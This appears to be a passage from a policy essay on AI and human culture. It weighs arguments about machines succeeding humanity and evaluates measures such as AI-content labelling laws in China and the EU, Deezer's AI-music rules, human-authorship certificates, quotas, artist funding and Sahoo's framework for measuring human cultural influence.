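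Kulveit's direct arguments are more useful. Extinction is irreversible, people understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk it, and most want their children to inherit the future. Kulveit also warns against moving from "some form of succession might be good" to "the form we are likely to get is good". Shiller assumes that designers can create whatever mind they wish, but the fierce competition Hanson hopes for would leave them much less choice.

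### A language, a religion and a concert

Suppose a language has no speakers left, but an archive keeps its grammar, stories and a thousand hours of recordings. The information has survived, but it isn't working as culture because it no longer affects what anyone does. People could still revive the language. Hebrew had almost no native speakers for many centuries before people made it an everyday language again, and modern Hebrew differs from biblical Hebrew.

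If machines began to speak the archived language to each other, Hanson could call their language a living descendant, while a critic could call it a new language built from the remains of the old one. They might agree about every word the machines said and still disagree about whether it was the same language. The same question about identity over time arises for Hebrew.

Outsiders can also keep a tradition going. Buddhism largely died out in India, where it began, but survived elsewhere in Asia among people who had adopted it. Few people would say it ended when the Indian monasteries emptied. This supports Moravec and Danaher by showing that a culture can outlive the population that created it.

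But those converts faced old age, illness and the loss of people they loved, all central concerns of Buddhist teaching. Some practices arguably need participants who have such experiences. A foreign choir can adopt a village's funeral songs because its members have funerals of their own. Even conscious machines may have nobody to mourn if their owners can restore them from backups. They could also recite a prayer perfectly without needing or hoping for anything.

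Danaher replies that robots with bodies like ours might see the world much as we do, and that pursuing knowledge and art doesn't depend on being prone to disease. This is plausible for mathematics but much less so for mourning. People who agreed that machines could continue only mathematics could still disagree about how bad it would be to lose funerals, because that is a question of value.

Suppose machines go on composing string quartets after the last person has died. Other machines rank the quartets, and the highest-ranked ones influence later quartets, so cultural evolution continues. If the machines are conscious and enjoy the music, the quartets have an audience, and Danaher would probably see a future worth hoping for.

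If nothing experiences the music, even Shiller's argument gives no reason to welcome the result, because it depends on our successors being conscious. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody saw it. Someone who agrees could still value music that nobody experiences, but that would be a strange reason to give up humanity.

Danaher would judge whether machines are conscious by their behavior, as we do with other people. That is riskier with systems trained on human writing, since they may describe joy only because people do. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether machines are conscious.

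Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious affects how much better their lives would have to be to justify replacing people. Suppose artificial lives would contain k times as much well-being as human lives on the same resources if the machines were conscious, and none if they weren't. Replacement then has the higher expected value only if the chance that they are conscious is above 1/k. That chance must exceed 25% if k is 4, but only 0.1% if k is 1,000, and many people would take the second result as a reason to distrust the calculation. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. People who kept humanity going could still choose replacement later, once they understood consciousness better, but unconscious machines could never discover that replacement had been a mistake.

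## Which measures could protect human culture, and would they work?

So far, governments and companies have mostly tried labeling AI-generated content. Labels help people choose, but they don't provide income for musicians, train judges or keep rare recipes in use. Other measures aim to do those things directly, though few have been tested against the effects of AI.

### What the labeling laws require

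A visible label shows people that AI made something. A provenance record is hidden information, such as a watermark or a note in the file, that lets a program work out where the content came from. Platforms can use these records to add visible labels if nobody has removed the records.

Since September 2025, China has required AI companies both to put visible labels on content that could mislead the public and to embed a record in the file, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025). Platforms must label a post as AI-made if they find such a record, as possibly AI-made if a user reports that it is, and as suspected AI content if they have only other evidence. But Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* describes a gap in the rules that lets users ask for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility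 for labeling it and the company keeps logs for at least six months.

The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. Organizations that use AI must visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. These duties began in August 2026, but AI systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output (Loupia, 2026, *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

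Much of culture is exempt from the EU's labelling rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI-generated fantasy novel needs no visible label. Neither does an AI-written newspaper article if an editor has checked its substance and somebody takes legal responsibility for it. Films with deepfakes of real actors need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the film. Private individuals don't have to label their deepfakes, and platforms that only pass content on aren't liable.

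These exceptions make sense in a law against deception. But they mean that a reader who wants a novel written by a person has to rely on a bookseller to check for the hidden mark and tell her the result.

### How well labeling works

By February 2026, Chinese regulators had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). In April they summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, over poor labeling (Jiang, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports 5.61 million removals in a broader campaign that also covered violent content and impersonation. None of these totals shows what share of AI content is labeled.

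An independent audit gives a better idea of how labeling works in the EU. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 closely. They identified 43 deepfakes among posts found by searching for sensitive topics such as war, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly half. They also uploaded content from ten AI tools with its provenance records intact, but the platforms labeled only 61% of it and often removed the records.

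Labeling seems to be improving. Of the AI content the researchers identified in the 500 posts, 58% carried a label or another visible disclosure, compared with about half at best in earlier audits. The EU's marking duty also did not yet apply to older AI systems. But the researchers counted only content with clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

Partial labeling can mislead people. Suppose half the posts in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 58% of them. About 30% of the unlabeled posts are still AI-made, though viewers may assume that people made them. To reduce that share to 5%, the platform would have to label about 95% of AI posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues review studies which found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabeled, and less likely to believe true claims that are labeled. Labeled posts can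 also get less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

Labeling human work as AI hurts the people who made it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels. YouTube has since begun letting creators remove some automatic labels, which helps creators whose work was mislabeled but also those who want to hide their use of AI.

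### AI music rules and human-made certificates

Besides labelling AI tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations, Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete those used for fraud or not played for six months (PCWPlus, *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*). A switch for hiding fully AI-generated music from search results is due by the end of the year (Wendel). The public seems to want such measures. In Deezer's survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on all AI music and 60% wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts (Wendel).

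This is a promising way to protect human music because it affects what people hear without banning anything they choose to play. But it depends on accurate detection. Deezer says it filters out 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). At 90,000 AI tracks a day, about 90 would still get through. The 99.9% figure doesn't cover human tracks flagged by mistake. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of 80,000 human tracks a day, 800 would disappear from recommendations, and a new artist with few listeners might never find out why.

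The exclusion from recommendations applies only to fully AI-generated tracks, so a singer who uses AI to clean up a recording can still be recommended. This is good for people who use AI to complement their own work. But someone could try to get around the rule by adding a few seconds of real guitar to an AI track.

One measure is to certify human work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. It allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, and relies largely on the author's word. A certificate becomes more useful as AI content spreads, but also more tempting to fake. If 1,000 human-written books carry a mark and 1% of 20,000 AI-written books falsely carry it, 200 of the 1,200 marked books, or one in six, are fakes. Asking authors for drafts would make cheating harder, though AI can write drafts too.

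### Protecting variety

Labels don't prevent homogenization if everyone uses the same chatbot. Hodel and West's experiment suggests that governments could help by funding several independent models, provided the models learn from different data.

Language communities can also build their own systems. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, developed speech recognition for the Māori language using recordings from volunteers. Sahoo proposes giving communities a legal right to keep their cultural material out of AI training or set conditions on its use. This right would protect a ceremony from commercial imitation, but it could also make rare variants even less common. If a village withholds its cassava recipe, chatbots may keep giving people, including the villagers' grandchildren, the version without the long soak.

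Another option is to require AI systems to produce varied output. Sahoo proposes a minimum diversity score. The score is the entropy of AI output divided by the entropy of human output, with a maximum of 1. Entropy is higher when output is spread more evenly across categories such as languages and artistic traditions.

Suppose 90% of a country's human-made songs are in one language and 10% in another, while AI songs are split 95% to 5%. The AI scores 0.61, so a minimum of 0.8 would force it to produce a larger share of songs in the smaller language. But if human songwriters shifted to the same 95% to 5% split, the AI's score would rise to 1 even though the smaller language had lost half its share of human-made songs. Sahoo acknowledges that regulators would have to adjust the minimum if human culture became less diverse. The choice of categories also matters, because a model could score well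 by writing the same love song in both languages.

Archives of text from before ChatGPT are a simpler safeguard. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original data prevented the worst effects of model collapse, and large web archives already exist. But these archives can't supply new human ideas, and they contain little from communities that pass on their culture through speech. Recording oral traditions is more urgent than saving more web pages, because the people who know them may die before anyone records them.

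### Paying human makers

Friedmann (2023) argues in *Copyright as Affirmative Action for Human Authors Until the Singularity* that society should give human creativity preferential treatment. American courts already require a human author for copyright. This makes a fully AI-written novel riskier to publish, because competitors could copy it. The requirement does little for a guitarist who plays on advertisements, since an advertiser may not care whether anyone copies 30 seconds of background music.

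Licensing makes AI companies pay for the work they use. Sahoo would require them to share licensing revenue so that human creators can still earn a living. But if €100 million were divided equally among a million creators, each would get €100. Dividing it by popularity would give some people a real income, but mostly those already successful. Either way, the money pays for past work and doesn't necessarily fund new work.

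Quotas guarantee human work a place. French radio stations have had to play a minimum share of French-language songs since the 1990s. Some met the quota by repeating a few hits, so a 2016 law limited how much the ten most-played songs could count toward it. A quota for human-made music could fail in the same way, protecting a few stars without giving other musicians more airtime. UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity supports countries' right to use quotas and subsidies, and its 2025 world conference on cultural policy included discussion of AI. Neither can force a streaming service to play human music.

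Public funding can buy people time to practice. In 2022 Ireland began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists, chosen by lottery from eligible applicants, at a cost of about €34 million a year. Recipients spent more time on their art than artists who had lost the draw. The trial wasn't designed to test protection against AI, and funding artists doesn't guarantee them an audience. One advantage of a lottery is that officials only have to decide who is an artist, not whose art is best.

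### Keeping people in practice

Schools can have students write a first draft or attempt a proof before they consult AI. This keeps students practising and may keep their work varied. It works only if they make the attempt themselves, so teachers would need to supervise some of the work or question students about it afterwards.

Getting employers to train beginners may be harder. Since 2017, large British employers have paid a levy that they can spend on apprenticeships. In England, the number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter in the levy's first year, and many employers used the money to train existing staff. A similar levy to protect entry-level jobs from AI would need to pay specifically for beginners.

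Governments can also reserve decisions for people. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. This right can protect a tenant facing eviction, but it may not preserve the skills of a judge who only approves AI recommendations.

In the housing court described earlier, the city could pick cases at random and have human judges decide them without seeing the AI's recommendation. If each judge can hear 1,000 cases a year, reserving a fifth of the court's 10,000 cases would keep two judges busy full-time, or four half-time. They would see ordinary cases as well as those in which somebody could afford to appeal. The city could also compare their decisions with the AI's. But if the AI were clearly fairer, some tenants would get worse decisions so that human judges could maintain their skills.

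### Sahoo's four tiers

Sahoo combines several of these measures in a four-tier framework, which nobody has yet tried.

| Tier | What it would do | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Track human influence over culture and trigger a review if it falls | Measuring social contact requires surveys and logs from people's devices |
| Citizen assemblies | Set binding cultural priorities for AI systems | Organized groups could capture them |
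| Deployment standards | Protect creators' incomes, check training data for diversity and restrict manipulative AI companions | Regulators may lack the skills or staff to enforce them |
| International coordination | Recognize countries' standards and recommend pauses in an emergency | Countries with leading AI companies may not join |

With AI companions, for example, regulators would first measure how much time people spend with them instead of with each other. An assembly would then decide what role the companions should play. One community might worry most about emotional dependence, and another about the loss of advice from relatives. The resulting standards could ban designs that exploit loneliness and require companions to refer users in crisis to a person.

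The assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, which is slow compared with AI development, so Sahoo would require approval before companies could release a new kind of cultural AI system. The paper proves that such a system causes no cultural disempowerment while it waits for approval, but only because nobody is using it yet. The proof doesn't show that the assembly would make a good decision. The delay could also hold back a useful tool for teaching an endangered language.

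### How an average can hide a loss

Sahoo's index of human influence is the weighted average of four components, each scored from 0 to 1. Production is the share of people's attention that goes to human-made work. Selection is the share of choices about what to distribute that have meaningful human oversight. Participation is the share of social time that people spend with other people instead of AI. Diversity is the entropy score described above.

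Suppose the four weights are equal and a country gets these invented scores:

| Component | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Selection | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Participation | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Diversity | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Index | 0.75 | 0.75 |

People have lost most of their say over what gets distributed, but the index hasn't changed. If the country gave production a weight of 0.4, selection 0.1, participation 0.3 and diversity 0.2, the index would rise from 0.82 to about 0.88. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root would show this loss better, because one very low score pulls down the result. That result falls from 0.73 to 0.55.

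Sahoo partly solves this by requiring a review whenever any component falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. A drop from 0.50 to 0.10 would almost certainly trigger one. But if the limit were five percentage points a year, selection could fall by four points a year for a decade without triggering a review. The framework also includes warning thresholds for each component, which could catch a slow decline if the assembly set them high enough.

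The components also have problems. For example, people count as overseeing selection only if they override the algorithm's recommendations at a minimum rate. A careful editor who agrees with most recommendations could fail this test, while a careless one could pass by rejecting songs at random.

### Who would decide what culture is?

In Sahoo's framework, citizens chosen by lottery would set the weights and thresholds. Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalized groups would have guaranteed seats in proportion to their "cultural stake". This could keep a majority from ignoring them, but somebody would first have to decide which groups count and how large a stake each has. People who belong to several communities, or disagree with their own community's leaders, might have no representative.

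Governments could also use cultural protection to control what people say. China's rules on micro-dramas, which are very short television episodes, have required a prominent notice in every AI-made episode since September 2026. According to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), the same regulation bans micro-dramas that distort ethnic history or denigrate fine traditional Chinese culture. The notice helps viewers choose what to watch, but the ban lets officials decide which accounts of history viewers may see. An agency that approves cultural AI systems could easily both inform viewers and restrict what they see.

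Even well-meaning protection can stop a culture from changing. If officials recorded one cassava recipe as authentic and funded only cooks who followed it, they might preserve the long soak but discourage cooks from finding a safer method. Sahoo recognizes this risk and proposes that assemblies renew their decisions regularly. Funding people's time, teaching and meeting places would also help, as long as funders don't specify what people must produce.

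### Competition and people's own preferences

Limiting the use of AI is harder when competitors don't do the same. A publisher that pays translators may lose customers to one that uses AI, and a country with strict rules may worry that AI companies will go elsewhere. The EU reduces this problem by applying its marking rules to foreign companies whose AI output is used in the EU, so companies can't avoid the rules just by moving abroad. Sahoo similarly proposes making it easier to sell AI systems across countries that recognize each other's standards. Both approaches work better for large markets than for a small country acting alone.

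Rules are harder to justify when people prefer what AI gives them. Labels on AI content and Deezer's planned switch let listeners choose for themselves. Quotas and bans override people's preferences, and subsidies make everyone pay for work that some people don't want. Many art forms, though, can be protected without majority support. A choir can thrive with forty singers while the rest of the town listens to AI music. But decisions made in courts and schools affect people who would have chosen otherwise, so the public has to decide together how much efficiency to give up to keep people able to do that work.
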